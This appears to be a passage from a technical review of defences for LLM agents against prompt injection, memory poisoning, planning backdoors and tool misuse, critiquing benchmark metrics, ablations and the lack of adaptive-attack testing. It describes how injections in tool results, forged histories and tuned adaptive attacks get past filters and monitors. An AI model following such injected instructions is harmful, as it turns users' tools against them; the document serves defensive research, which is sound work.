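Which defence ranks higher can depend on the measure. Averaged over the six risks, AIR has much lower attack success than AgentSpec (1.1% against 17.4%), but AgentSpec has higher safe completion (75.7% against 70.1%). These averages count every risk equally, which is unlikely to match how often each occurs in a real kitchen or office. Combining checks clearly helps with safe completion, where the full set of six averaged 99.6%, though much of the gain depends on the recovery step.

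A single combined score can also be misleading. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) subtracts the attack success rate from the completion rate on harmless tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores zero, the same as one that completes every harmless task but obeys every attack. Because harmless and attacked tasks are separate runs, the score also doesn't measure whether an agent that resists an attack still does what the user asked.

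Attack success rate also doesn't measure how far an attack got. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested attacks that persist in an agent's saved files or skills, and found that systems with nearly identical attack success rates can stop attacks at different stages. One defence might reject a poisoned skill before the agent saves it, while another might block only the final action, leaving the skill in place for the next session.

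### What SafeHarness improved

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on the first 200 of the 2,000 tasks in Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection. They used three harnesses, which are the programs that run an agent's loop. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, Multi-Agent adds a critic that can ask for revisions, and Self-Evolving stores reusable skills in memory. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in each harness with and without its thinking mode, for six combinations.

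The agent attempted each task without an attack and then under five attack scenarios: instructions added to the task, instructions in tool results, altered tool descriptions, a false conversation history, and a mixture of these. The researchers report that SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and attack success by about 42%, both in relative terms. The table shows simple averages over the six combinations, calculated from the published results.

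| Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Attack success | Safe, meaningful response under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 52% | 41% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 43% | 41% | 53% |
| External filter | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| LlamaFirewall's approach | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| SafeHarness | 33% | 30% | 60% |

Unsafe behaviour fell by about 21 percentage points and attack success by about 22. SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in all six combinations, but on average the agent still behaved unsafely in a third of the tasks that it didn't fail outright. The improvement was smallest for Multi-Agent in thinking mode, at 14.5 points. This is outside the range of 22.7 to 23.7 points that the paper's text gives for all three harnesses in that mode.

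The published "attack success" numbers match the share of attacked tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely, whether or not it did what the attacker wanted. This matters because unprotected agents were unsafe in about 44% of all tasks even without an attack, and attacks raised that to 52%. With SafeHarness, the figure was about 30% both with and without attacks.

About 14 of the 22 points therefore come from safer behaviour on tasks that were already dangerous, and the other 8 from cancelling the average effect of the attacks. Both are useful, but "42% fewer successful attacks" describes only a small part of the improvement. Self-Evolving without thinking was a large exception to the average. The agent behaved unsafely in 34% of all tasks when nobody attacked and in 54% after a false history, even with SafeHarness running.

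A safety policy in the prompt, the simplest defence, reduced unsafe behaviour by about 11 points, compared with 21 for SafeHarness. In the Multi-Agent harness under attack, the policy even produced a slightly higher share of responses that were both safe and meaningful (62.3% against 59.4%, without thinking). The researchers don't report results for the policy and SafeHarness together, so it's unclear how much SafeHarness's four layers add for a developer who has already written a good prompt.

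Their preprint also lacks a layer-by-layer ablation. It compares five complete defences that differ in several ways at once. For example, SafeHarness has tool permissions and rollback, which the tested version of LlamaFirewall lacks. The agent may have become safer because it had more checks, wherever they sat, although Lin and colleagues describe the depth of integration as the only thing that varies. In ReAct without thinking, SafeHarness blocked 1,152 actions and the LlamaFirewall version blocked 168, but the published totals are not broken down by layer.

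### LlamaFirewall as a comparison

Both teams used LlamaFirewall as a baseline without its code scanner. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the injection detector and the audit of the agent's reasoning with components from their own system. Xiao and colleagues used both checks but left out the scanner because their tasks involve no code. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) calls the audit "still experimental".

In the household tests, LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of injections in tool results from 54.8% to 25.9%, but direct injection still succeeded 58.5% of the time. The audit is designed to check whether the agent's behaviour matches what the user asked for, so it is unlikely to flag microwaving a credit card when the user's own request includes it.

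When the researchers replaced the agent's tool call with a hazardous one, LlamaFirewall raised an alarm in every task, yet the hazard still occurred in 62.2% of them and the agent never finished the chore. They don't explain why the hazard so often occurred despite the alarm. They may have connected LlamaFirewall to the agent incorrectly, so this result is weak evidence against it.

### Are four layers necessary and sufficient?

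Lin and colleagues argue that their four layers are both necessary and sufficient to cover an agent's life cycle. They consider the layers sufficient because each phase of the cycle (input processing, decision making, action execution and state update) has its own layer. They consider all four necessary because each provides something the others cannot, namely clean input, safe decisions, limited privileges and recovery.

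In the household tests, the accident rate during execution was 91.1% with SafeHarness and 95.6% without a guard, a difference of two tasks. The design explains this result, because the call itself was harmless and a rollback requires a diagnosed injection. SafeHarness has a layer for the state update phase, but that layer doesn't check for this kind of damage.

The number of phases also depends on how someone divides the process. *HarnessRisk* (2026) divides the work of a harness into six responsibilities and found that configuration, the way a developer sets up the harness, was the most vulnerable in all three harnesses it tested. Configuration happens largely before the four-phase cycle begins. If "sufficient" means only that every phase on Lin and colleagues' list has a layer, the claim is true by construction, and a developer can't use it to judge how safe the agent is.

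The available evidence suggests that a particular layer is not always necessary, because another check can stop at least some of the same actions. In one published SafeHarness log, the Constrain layer blocks a command to list a system directory. In another, Verify blocks almost the same command. In the S³ results, checks on plans and tool calls stopped all memory poisoning without inspecting the memory. These checks are an imperfect substitute, since the agent finished fewer chores with them than with A-MemGuard.

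The household tests aren't a neutral test of SafeHarness, though. Xiao and colleagues built the benchmark and used rules suited to its hazards, and two of them also created AIR, the only single check that handled accidents during execution. Lin and colleagues designed SafeHarness to stop attackers who tamper with text, tool descriptions and history, not to prevent accidents such as spills. It is also unclear whether the tests included SafeHarness's fourth layer. For the other five risks, SafeHarness kept attack success between 2.2% and 6.7%, even though its original evaluation used files, emails and shell commands rather than household tasks.

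It did much worse at completing tasks, with safe completion at 3.0% for planning backdoors and 31.1% for direct injection. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report that SafeHarness preserves usefulness in most settings. The two findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues count any meaningful response as completion, including a refusal, which is the right answer for most Agent-SafetyBench tasks. A blocked agent that explains why it stopped may therefore count as complete in their study and as a failure in the other.

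The coverage objection applies to S³ too. Xiao and colleagues don't test the output stage, and they acknowledge that risks can arise between stages. For example, the guard may approve a plan that is safe at the time, but the situation may change before the agent acts. A zero in every column means that six checks stopped six known risks, each with a check designed for it.

### Experiments that are missing

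The most obvious missing experiment is one that removes one check at a time from the full S³ set. The paper's appendix reports similar results when the single-check tests are repeated with a weaker guard model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it doesn't test removals or pairs, or report Shapley values. Six removals would take about 3,800 runs at the apparent size of the main experiment. Exact Shapley values would require testing 56 untested combinations, or about 35,000 runs, although sampling random orders of adding the checks would give an estimate with fewer runs.

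Removing a group of checks might be more useful. AgentSpec, AgentSpec* and AIR all rely on rules that suit the benchmark's hazards. Without them, only the input filter, the memory check and ParseData would remain. Judging by the single-check results, the remaining checks would stop memory poisoning and injections in tool results but almost none of the planning backdoors, wrong tool calls or accidents. If so, most of the protection against those last three risks comes from rules that someone has to write in advance.

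Removing each of SafeHarness's four layers in turn would be a start, but the results would need careful interpretation. Removing Verify would also disable rollback, so the measured effect of Verify would include rollback's contribution. Adding the rollback layer alone would have no effect. A separate experiment should keep all four layers and cut the feedback links between them. Lin and colleagues call these links "especially valuable" against mixed attacks, but no published comparison isolates their effect.

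Researchers can make such tests easier by building defences with layers that can be switched on and off from the start. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in safety-critical control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers that researchers can turn on separately, apart from a few that depend on others. They can also disable its safety adviser, limit it to advice, or give it a veto that either can or cannot be overridden. With similar switches, an outside team could run S³ and SafeHarness on the same tasks, write the rules before seeing the hazards, and include harmless tasks to measure how much each check interferes with legitimate work.

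## What do safety primitives add when workflows are designed automatically?

People chose the layers in SafeHarness and S³ and decided where each one runs. A program can make these decisions instead by proposing a workflow, running it on practice tasks and using the results to propose a better one. This process favors adding a safety primitive only if the primitive improves the workflow's score, so which primitives the program adds depends largely on how the score is calculated.

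Earlier programs that design workflows automatically aimed mainly for accuracy. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) represents each workflow as code and improves it with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of edited versions and spends more trials on the promising branches. It reports an average gain of 5.7% over earlier methods on six benchmarks. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single complex workflow wastes resources on easy questions. Its system, MaAS, learns a distribution over many designs and produces a workflow for each question. AutoRAS also writes a workflow for each question, but it includes safety primitives in its vocabulary and robustness in its score.

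### How AutoRAS learns

Each training run has four steps:

1. A small neural network, the policy, reads the question and any warnings from earlier runs, then writes a sequence of primitives.
2. The compiler turns the sequence into a workflow, and the software runs it.
3. A monitor, which is a language model, reads the log, looks for nine kinds of failure and writes a one-sentence summary of what went wrong.
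4. The software adjusts the policy according to the run's score, and the analyzer turns the monitor's warnings into extra guidance for the prompts.

AutoRAS tries four sequences for each training question. The policy has 4.29 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. Calls to the language models take up over 90% of the training time. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Yue and colleagues trained the policy on 40 questions for $0.33.

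The score of a sequence X, called its reward, is

R(X) = αu + ρr_ext + ηr_int − βc.

Here u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1. External robustness is r_ext = (1 − p)^j, where j is the number of safeguard violations from outside, such as a successful injection. Internal robustness is r_int = (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of failures the workflow itself causes, such as forgetting earlier information. Each violation or failure therefore multiplies its robustness term by 1 − p. Yue and colleagues set ρ and η to 0.1 and β to 0.2, but they don't publish α or p.

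Suppose α is 1, p is 0.1 and every run costs 0.5. A correct run with no failures earns 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.1. A correct run with two external violations earns 1.081, and a wrong answer with no failures earns 0.1.

AutoRAS uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which is trained to make the probability of each sequence proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead push the policy towards whichever design scores best. A GFlowNet can be pictured as water running through branching pipes, where each junction is an unfinished sequence and each branch adds a symbol. The policy's probabilities determine how the water divides at each junction. All the water that enters a junction must leave it, and the amount that reaches each finished sequence should equal that sequence's reward.

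The training loss for this is called trajectory balance:

L = (log P(X) + log Z − log R(X))²,

averaged over the sequences that the policy tries. Z is a learned number that stands for the total reward of all sequences. The loss is zero when P(X) = R(X)/Z, so training raises the probability of a sequence that has less than its share and lowers the probability of one that has more.

This approach suits workflow design because different workflows can work equally well, and the policy can keep several of them. But the published formula favours designs that the grammar can write as several equivalent sequences, such as a group of identical reasoners. Each sequence gets a probability proportional to its reward, so a workflow with two sequences gets about twice the probability of an equally good workflow with one. Yue and colleagues describe equivalent sequences as sharing reward, but the formula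 doesn't divide the reward between them.

*RAAS*, another method for designing agent workflows, identifies two broader problems with scores of this kind. A score from a single run partly reflects chance, and an absolute score depends on the question's difficulty as well as the design's quality, so easy questions make weak designs look good. Both problems seem to apply to AutoRAS, because its models run at a temperature of 1 and Z as published doesn't depend on the question. Any workflow that happens to get an easy question therefore earns a high reward.

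### What the reward encourages

In the worked example, the policy should learn to write the correct, failure-free sequence eleven times as often as the wrong one, but only 1.02 times as often as the correct one with two violations. Even if the external robustness term dropped to zero, the reward would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0, so an unsafe run that reaches the right answer is hardly penalised. Most of the incentive to add safety primitives has to come from u, because a successful attack usually makes the answer wrong.

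Yue and colleagues found that raising either weight, ρ or η, lowered accuracy, which they attribute to a bias towards defensive behaviour. Larger weights would also weaken the preference for correct sequences in a policy that writes sequences in proportion to their reward. With both weights at 0.5, the correct run in the example has a reward of 1.9 and the wrong one 0.9, so the policy would write the correct sequence only about twice as often as the wrong one.

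The monitor also encourages safety primitives directly. One of its nine failure types is "weak verification", and the example in its instructions is a workflow without dedicated verification steps such as the trajectory audit and the cross-agent check. The monitor can therefore mark down a workflow for omitting these steps, even if they would have changed nothing.

In the paper's case study, the policy wrote simple chains with one safety primitive early in training. After about 30 training runs, it combined several kinds of safety primitive with parallel branches. Yue and colleagues write that such structures emerge during training "rather than being manually imposed". Nobody specified the exact workflows, but people did write the instruction that treats missing checks as a failure. The case study therefore shows that the policy learned to add checks, but it doesn't show that the policy discovered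 they were useful.

### The main test

Yue and colleagues tested AutoRAS on 153 MMLU questions, 80 questions from MS MARCO (a reading-comprehension collection), 486 hard maths problems and 24 programming tasks. They attacked a random half of the agents in each multi-agent workflow, and the model itself in single-model systems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four collections, with GPT-4o-mini in every agent. A program counts as accurate if it runs and does what the task requires, and an incomplete program gets half marks.

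| System | Without attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.00 | 50.38 | 7.62 |
| G-Safeguard | 59.10 | 41.87 | 17.23 |
| MaAS | 68.72 | 50.29 | 18.43 |
| AFlow | 71.51 | 57.25 | 14.26 |
| AgentPrune | 68.41 | 62.03 | 6.38 |
| AutoRAS | 74.27 | 72.14 | 2.13 |

AutoRAS had the highest average both with and without attacks, and the smallest drop between the two. It led AFlow by under three points without attacks and by almost fifteen under attack. Under attack, AutoRAS solved about 99 more of the 486 maths problems than AFlow, a difference far too large to be chance. On the programming tasks, AFlow did better without attacks and the two systems tied under attack.

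The comparison isn't entirely fair to AFlow and MaAS. Yue and colleagues describe two later attacks as unseen during training, which implies that AutoRAS trained on the main ones. They don't report training the other systems on those attacks, and AFlow's search aims for accuracy on ordinary tasks. The gap therefore reflects both the safety primitives and practice against the test's attacks. Running AFlow's search with the five primitives and with attacked tasks to practise on would help to separate the two effects. Yue and colleagues also limited AFlow to 20 rounds of search and to GPT-4o-mini, although it normally uses a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well.

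G-Safeguard did worse under attack than an undefended single model on all four collections, even though it is a defence. In its designers' tests, it had reduced attack success to about the level before the agents' discussion. Yue and colleagues used the official implementation in a fixed configuration with six agents. If they didn't retrain its classifier on their attacks, it may have failed to detect them. It can also do little for a group in which half the agents are compromised from the start. The test is therefore weak evidence against G-Safeguard in the conditions it was made for.

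Yue and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with three other models. Each cell gives accuracy without and then under attack.

| Model in every agent | Single model | AFlow | AgentPrune | AutoRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.2 → 68.6 | 82.4 → 70.6 | 81.7 → 76.5 | 83.0 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 → 64.7 | 90.2 → 71.9 | 88.9 → 86.9 | 90.9 → 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.2 → 67.3 | 81.7 → 68.6 | 79.7 → 75.2 | 84.3 → 83.0 |
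| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4 → 61.4 | 88.2 → 75.2 | 85.6 → 83.0 | 91.5 → 90.2 |

AutoRAS was the most accurate under attack with all four models. But with DeepSeek-V3.1, AgentPrune lost the same number of points and answered only three fewer questions correctly. AgentPrune has no safety primitives. It removes unhelpful links between agents, which saves money and may also keep a hostile message from spreading. A good arrangement of ordinary agents can therefore come close to AutoRAS's result, at least with one of the models. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the test doesn't show how much the primitives would add to a more recent one.

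### Removing parts of the vocabulary

An ablation isolates the effect of the safety primitives better than a comparison of whole systems does. Yue and colleagues removed symbols from AutoRAS's vocabulary and retrained the policy on MMLU, with GPT-4o-mini in every agent.

| Vocabulary | Without attack | Under attack | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 symbols | 83.01% | 82.35% | $0.67 |
| No safety primitives | 81.70% | 75.16% | $0.65 |
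| Chains only | 81.70% | 78.43% | $0.59 |
| Safety primitives, but only direct answering for the task itself | 81.05% | 79.74% | $0.55 |
| Minimal set: direct answering and ensembling, no safety primitives | 77.78% | 73.20% | $0.42 |

Removing the safety primitives lowered accuracy under attack by 7.19 points, the largest loss from removing any single category of symbol. Accuracy without attacks fell by only 1.31 points, so the primitives mostly added protection rather than just extra attempts at the question. Spending is unlikely to explain the difference, because the version without the primitives cost almost as much.

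The version that could solve tasks only by answering directly had no step-by-step reasoner, ensemble, code-writing step or polishing step, but it kept the safety primitives. Its accuracy fell by only 1.31 points under attack, to 79.74%, which was still higher than that of the version with every ordinary step and no safety primitives. This may be partly because the safety primitives also do ordinary work. For example, SAFE_Hygiene answers the question itself, so it can do the job of a missing reasoner.

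No test removes one safety primitive at a time, so the 7.19 points measure the combined effect of all five. SAFE_Filter alone might account for most of that effect. The main attack on MMLU is an order to give a wrong answer, which is the kind of text that a filter removes, and SAFE_ToolGuard has almost nothing to do on a multiple-choice test. Training and testing cost $0.67 per run, so removing each primitive in turn would cost about $3.35, and running all 30 combinations that Yue and colleagues haven't tested would cost about $20. Each training run takes two to six hours, so the 30 combinations would take 60 to 180 hours if run one after another.

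### How precise is the 7-point difference?

The 7.19-point difference amounts to 11 of the 153 questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions, is about 3.1 points for the full vocabulary and 3.5 for the version without safety primitives. If the scores had come from two separate groups of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −2 to 16 points, a range that includes zero.

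Both versions answered the same questions, however, so it is better to compare them only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there were 25 of these, and the full version was right on 18 and the other version on 7. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If there were 35, split 23 to 12, the figure would be about 9%. Yue and colleagues report only the totals, not the number of questions on which the versions differed, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

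Neither calculation includes the randomness of training. A second policy trained on the same 40 questions would try different sequences and could learn different behavior. Yue and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the ablations, so the most we can say is that the effect is probably several points. The other differences in the table are smaller and less certain.

Some published numbers also conflict. The main comparison gives MaAS an accuracy of 76.01% under attack on MMLU, while the comparison of models and the cost comparison both give 66.01%. The lower figure corresponds to 101 correct answers out of 153, and the higher one doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. This isn't conclusive, because MaAS's score without attacks, 81.17%, doesn't either. The published average under attack, 50.29%, matches neither figure, since 76.01% would give 50.80% and 66.01% would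 give 48.30%. G-Designer, another comparison system, has a smaller mismatch, between 73.53% and 73.86%. These errors don't change AutoRAS's ranking, but they make small differences elsewhere in the paper harder to trust.

### Random warnings work surprisingly well

In another set of ablations, Yue and colleagues kept the whole vocabulary but changed what the policy learned from. All figures in this table are accuracies under attack.

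| Version | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoRAS | 82.35% | 54.94% |
| No external robustness in the reward | 76.47% | 47.95% |
| No internal robustness in the reward | 79.74% | 53.56% |
| No revision of prompts from feedback | 79.74% | 52.70% |
| No safety signal | 71.90% | 46.87% |
| Random monitor | 79.74% | 53.50% |

The safety signal is the monitor's text about what went wrong. Removing it caused the largest loss on both collections, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that feedback from execution is the main source of robustness. Without the signal, AutoRAS did slightly worse on MMLU than it had without any safety primitives. The difference is only five questions, but having the primitives available did not guarantee protection.

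The results with the random monitor make this explanation doubtful. This monitor ignores the log and reports each of the nine failures with a probability of 11%, using a standard sentence for each. About 65% of runs would therefore contain at least one random warning. With this monitor, AutoRAS still recovered three-quarters of the loss on MMLU and about four-fifths of the loss on maths. The gap between random warnings and no warnings on the maths problems is 32 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

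The most likely reason is that almost any warning helps. The analyzer turns the text into general advice, and its instructions include the example "Maintain consistent reasoning throughout and preserve context." Such a reminder may help an agent resist a hostile instruction even when it doesn't match a real failure. This explanation fits the earlier SafeHarness result, in which a safety policy in the prompt achieved about half as much as four layers of checks. It could be tested directly by giving every agent the same fixed warning and no monitor.

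Yue and colleagues suggest instead that random errors matter little because training combines many runs. This could explain why a noisy monitor does little damage, but it wouldn't explain why random warnings are so much better than no warnings.

On MMLU under attack, three real monitors did no better than the random one, which led to 79.74% accuracy. A monitor that read the whole log at once led to 75.16%, one that checked each step to 78.43%, and one that searched the log by repeatedly halving it to 79.74%. Only two monitors beat the random one, the standard monitor by four questions and a much more expensive one by three.

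The standard monitor agreed with human labels in 94.89% of 900 yes-or-no judgements, each about whether one kind of failure had occurred. Agreement can be high even when a monitor misses most failures. If failures made up only a tenth of the labels, a monitor that never reported one would be right 90% of the time. The monitor's recall would be more useful, but Yue and colleagues don't report it.

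The external robustness term is also puzzling, because it can change the reward by at most 0.1, yet AutoRAS solved 34 fewer maths problems under attack without it. Small rewards can add up over training, which could explain the difference. But it's unclear how the software counts external violations, because the published instructions for the monitor list only the nine internal failures.

### An unexplained line in the log

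In the chemistry log, the note beside the step that merges the three answers reads "Node was targeted but protected by defense", where a node is a step in the workflow. This note could matter more than any of these ablations.

A harmless explanation is that the software added a hostile instruction to the step's input and a defence then removed it. Another is that the software never delivers the attack if it finds a safety primitive in front of the node. In that case, part of the robustness would come from how the test is built, because adding a safety primitive would stop attacks whether or not its model could recognise them.

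The prompt printed for this step contains no hostile text. This fits both explanations, because the log might show the prompt only after cleaning. The log records no separate cleaning step at that point, and the filter at the start could clean only the question. That filter clearly received a real attack and removed it, so at least some of the protection in this run was genuine.

The code printed in the paper defines the primitives but leaves out the part that delivers attacks, so it can't show whether the test is flawed. That would require checking the attack code in the full release. Until someone does, the line is a reason to verify the result but isn't evidence of a flaw.

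### The vocabulary or the search?

Yue and colleagues also trained policies with the same primitives but other learning methods. Under attack on MMLU, the flow-based method reached 82.35% accuracy, Monte Carlo tree search 79.74%, REINFORCE (an older method) 75.82%, and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) 73.20%. Tree search cost about two and a half times as much as the flow-based method. PPO did no better with the safety primitives than the flow-based method did with the minimal vocabulary. The search method thus seems to matter about as much as having safety primitives to choose from.

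Other results suggest that AutoRAS needs little training data. After training on five MS MARCO questions, or about 20 runs, it answered 83.75% correctly under attack, compared with 76.25% for the best comparison system. Policies also transferred well between subjects. A policy trained on six programming tasks solved 56.38% of the maths problems under attack, slightly more than the policy trained on maths.

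Yue and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the policy learns general design principles. It may also mean that one sensible arrangement works for nearly every question, in which case the policy isn't adapting much. For example, a person could easily have chosen the arrangement of the workflow in the chemistry log.

The paper doesn't compare the search with that workflow, fixed in advance and used for every question, or with random legal sequences from the full vocabulary. Either comparison would show how much the search adds. If the fixed workflow also scored around 82% under attack, a developer could copy it and skip the training, but if it scored around 75%, the search would be worth the training.

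### Searching for rare failures

Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder (2025) also includes safety in its search, evolving multi-agent designs and scoring them on both safety and ability. Yue and colleagues cite it, but none of the eleven systems they compare with AutoRAS explicitly searches for both, so their results can't show whether AutoRAS finds safer designs than another search that includes safety.

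*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* defines a safe workflow differently, as one with a low value-at-risk, which is the loss that a run will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The loss can include breaches of safety, fairness or privacy. The method represents the possible workflows as paths through a graph, where each link is an agent that could do the next part of the job, and searches for a path with a low value-at-risk.

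This can lead to a different choice from an average score. Suppose one version of the travel assistant always asks an unnecessary question, which counts as a loss of 1. Another causes no trouble in 98% of runs but emails the passport to a thief in the other 2%, which counts as a loss of 30. The second version has the lower average loss, 0.6 compared with 1, but its value-at-risk at the 99% level is 30, so the risk-sensitive search would choose the first.

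AutoRAS has no comparable term. A run that leaks a passport and still gives the right answer would lose at most 0.1, the same as for any other breach. A developer could add a much larger penalty for such leaks, but it would affect training only if leaks occurred in the training runs. The MMLU policy was trained on 40 questions with four attempts at each, or 160 runs. A failure that occurs independently in 1% of runs would have about a one in five chance of never appearing in those 160.

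## Do the gains survive adaptive attacks and deployment?

AutoRAS, SafeHarness and S³ all reduced the success of static attacks, which are written in advance and not adapted to the defence. None of the three papers reports a test against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence, tries something, and changes whatever failed. Real attackers can do this, and many defences that looked strong against static attacks have done badly against adaptive ones.

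### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Suppose a developer tests the travel assistant on 100 hostile web pages and the filter catches 98. The 2% miss rate applies only to an attacker who picks one of those pages at random. An attacker who finds out which two pages got through will use those two every time.

In static tests, developers often run the attacks, fix the misses and run them again, as Yang did while writing AgentTrust's rules. Once the product is public, attackers can adapt to its defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tuned attacks against twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success near zero.

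Google's researchers describe the same problem in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They consider non-adaptive attacks a useful baseline, but expect a resourceful attacker to optimise against the defence in place, so they ran attacks adapted to each defence.

In an adaptive test, the attacker should know how the defence works, because a defence that relies on secrecy could fail once someone reads its code. This is a realistic assumption for AutoRAS, SafeHarness and S³, whose code is public. S³ also has a public library of safety skills, and each skill's file describes what the check inspects and the criteria it applies.

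The test also needs a stated limit on the attacker's attempts, tuning time and computing power. The number of attempts matters because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker can get that many attempts with little extra effort by planting a hostile page that thousands of assistants will read.

Finally, the test should measure what the whole workflow does. An attack that gets past a filter may still fail at the tool guard, so the filter's miss rate can overstate how often passports reach thieves. Testers make the opposite mistake when they tune attacks against one check at a time and never look for one that gets past all of them. They also have to record whether the workflow finished the user's task, for the reasons shown by the S³ results.

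*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) turns these requirements into a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, such as Progent and CaMeL. The attacker knows the policy. The tester records how many harmful actions go through, how much useful work the agent still completes compared with an undefended agent, how much the monitor slows it down, and how often the system asks the user for approval. Without the approval count, a system could show few successful attacks by passing every hard decision to the user. In June 2026, the paper left open whether such defences would keep attack success near zero against a strong, optimised attack.

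### How AutoRAS, SafeHarness and S³ were tested

AutoRAS comes closest to testing unfamiliar attacks. Yue and colleagues ran the trained policy, without further training, against stronger attack prompts from two existing benchmarks, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench (ASB).

| Collection | No attack | Original attacks | AgentHarm variant | ASB variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.01% | 82.35% | 81.17% | 81.70% |
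| MS MARCO | 90.00% | 88.75% | 86.25% | 85.00% |

AutoRAS correctly answered one or two fewer of the 153 MMLU questions and two or three fewer of the 80 MS MARCO questions under the new attacks than under the original ones. This is reasonable evidence that the policy did not just learn to resist the exact prompts it trained on.

But these new attack prompts aren't adaptive, because the benchmarks' creators wrote them for other systems and nobody revised them after seeing which ones AutoRAS resisted. The results also include no other system, so it's hard to tell how strong the variants are in this setting. AutoRAS's small loss would mean very little if an undefended model had also lost only a point or two. Yue and colleagues reasonably limit their claim to "structural robustness within the evaluated agentic threat model".

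In an adaptive test, the attacker would have a copy of the trained policy and the safety prompts, and could practise attacks on them. AutoRAS writes a workflow for each question, so the attacker couldn't be sure which checks would apply to a given question. This might give some protection, but the attacker could run the policy many times and learn which arrangements of checks it produces most often.

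Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness against fixed sets of attack texts. They wrote eight versions of the instruction added to the user's task and five of the one hidden in tool results, and the software picked one at random for each task. They tested every defence with texts from the same sets, which makes the comparison fairer. But the resulting rates are averages over the versions, and an attacker who could try all eight would do at least as well as the average and probably better. Lin and colleagues write that adaptive attackers who target SafeHarness's detection patterns "remain an open challenge", and they leave attackers who probe the system over several sessions to future work.

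S³ was also tested only against static attacks. Xiao and colleagues call one injection "adaptive", but nobody tuned it against a defence. Some of S³'s checks may withstand adaptive attacks better than others. Rewording an injection can help it get past the input filter, which judges the text itself. Rewording doesn't help against a rule against putting metal in a microwave, because the rule applies whatever text persuaded the agent to try it. An attacker would instead look for a hazard that no rule covers.

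### Defences that have faced adaptive attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks, which tried to make a model reveal secrets that the testers had given it. The attacker was a system built on a language model, and it revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's responses.

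Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a filter in ordinary application code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If these had been independent trials, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But adaptive attempts build on one another, so this calculation is little guide to how the filter would perform against a better attacker. The task also suits code unusually well because the developer knows in advance what must not get out, whereas no one can list every email the travel assistant shouldn't send.

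#### Restricting the action itself

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, also avoid relying on the model to recognise an attack. Their method, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens in every position. CoDA finds the positions that matter for security, such as the tool's name or the recipient of a message, and replaces the model's probabilities x̂ with the closest ones that a security policy allows:

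x̃ = argmin D_KL(y ‖ x̂), over all y in F.

F is the set of probabilities that satisfy the policy, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from x̂. Suppose a recipient's name is a single token. After reading a poisoned page, the model gives the thief a probability of 70%, Maria 20% and Tom 10%. If the policy allows only Maria and Tom, the thief's probability becomes zero and the other two keep their ratio, so Maria gets 67% and Tom 33%. CoDA repeats this at every refinement step, so the rest of the message can change to fit.

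With the correct policy for each task, the attack success rate was 0% under both static and adaptive attacks. Cardei and colleagues report that the agents still completed tasks at a competitive rate and that the extra computing time was practical.

The design nearly guarantees the zero. If the attacker needs a recipient whom the policy excludes, no wording can put that recipient into the call. This is a strength, but it makes writing a correct policy the hard part, as with Progent. The researchers supplied the correct policies for the headline result. In a second set of tests, language models chose the policies from the user's request, and both the protection and the number of completed tasks depended on those choices.

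A correct policy also leaves some harm possible. It may specify who receives the baggage fee without checking the amount. Replacing a forbidden value could also cause problems, since an email sending a passport to the thief might instead send it to Maria. A tool guard that blocked the call would avoid this, but it would also stop the agent.

#### Training on the agent's own failures

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of adding a step around it. They took successful runs of tool-using agents and inserted hostile instructions into some of the tool results. At each step, they sampled three actions from the agent they wanted to protect, and some of these actions followed the hostile instructions. A stronger model then explained why the correct action was better and what the bad ones could have led to. They trained the agent to produce this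 reasoning and then the correct action. The training set had 3,698 runs, built from 402 user tasks and only 38 malicious ones.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with static injections, attack success fell from 7.59% to 1.26% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% with Qwen3-8B. An adaptive attack that used a trained attacker model succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 60% against Meta SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injections.

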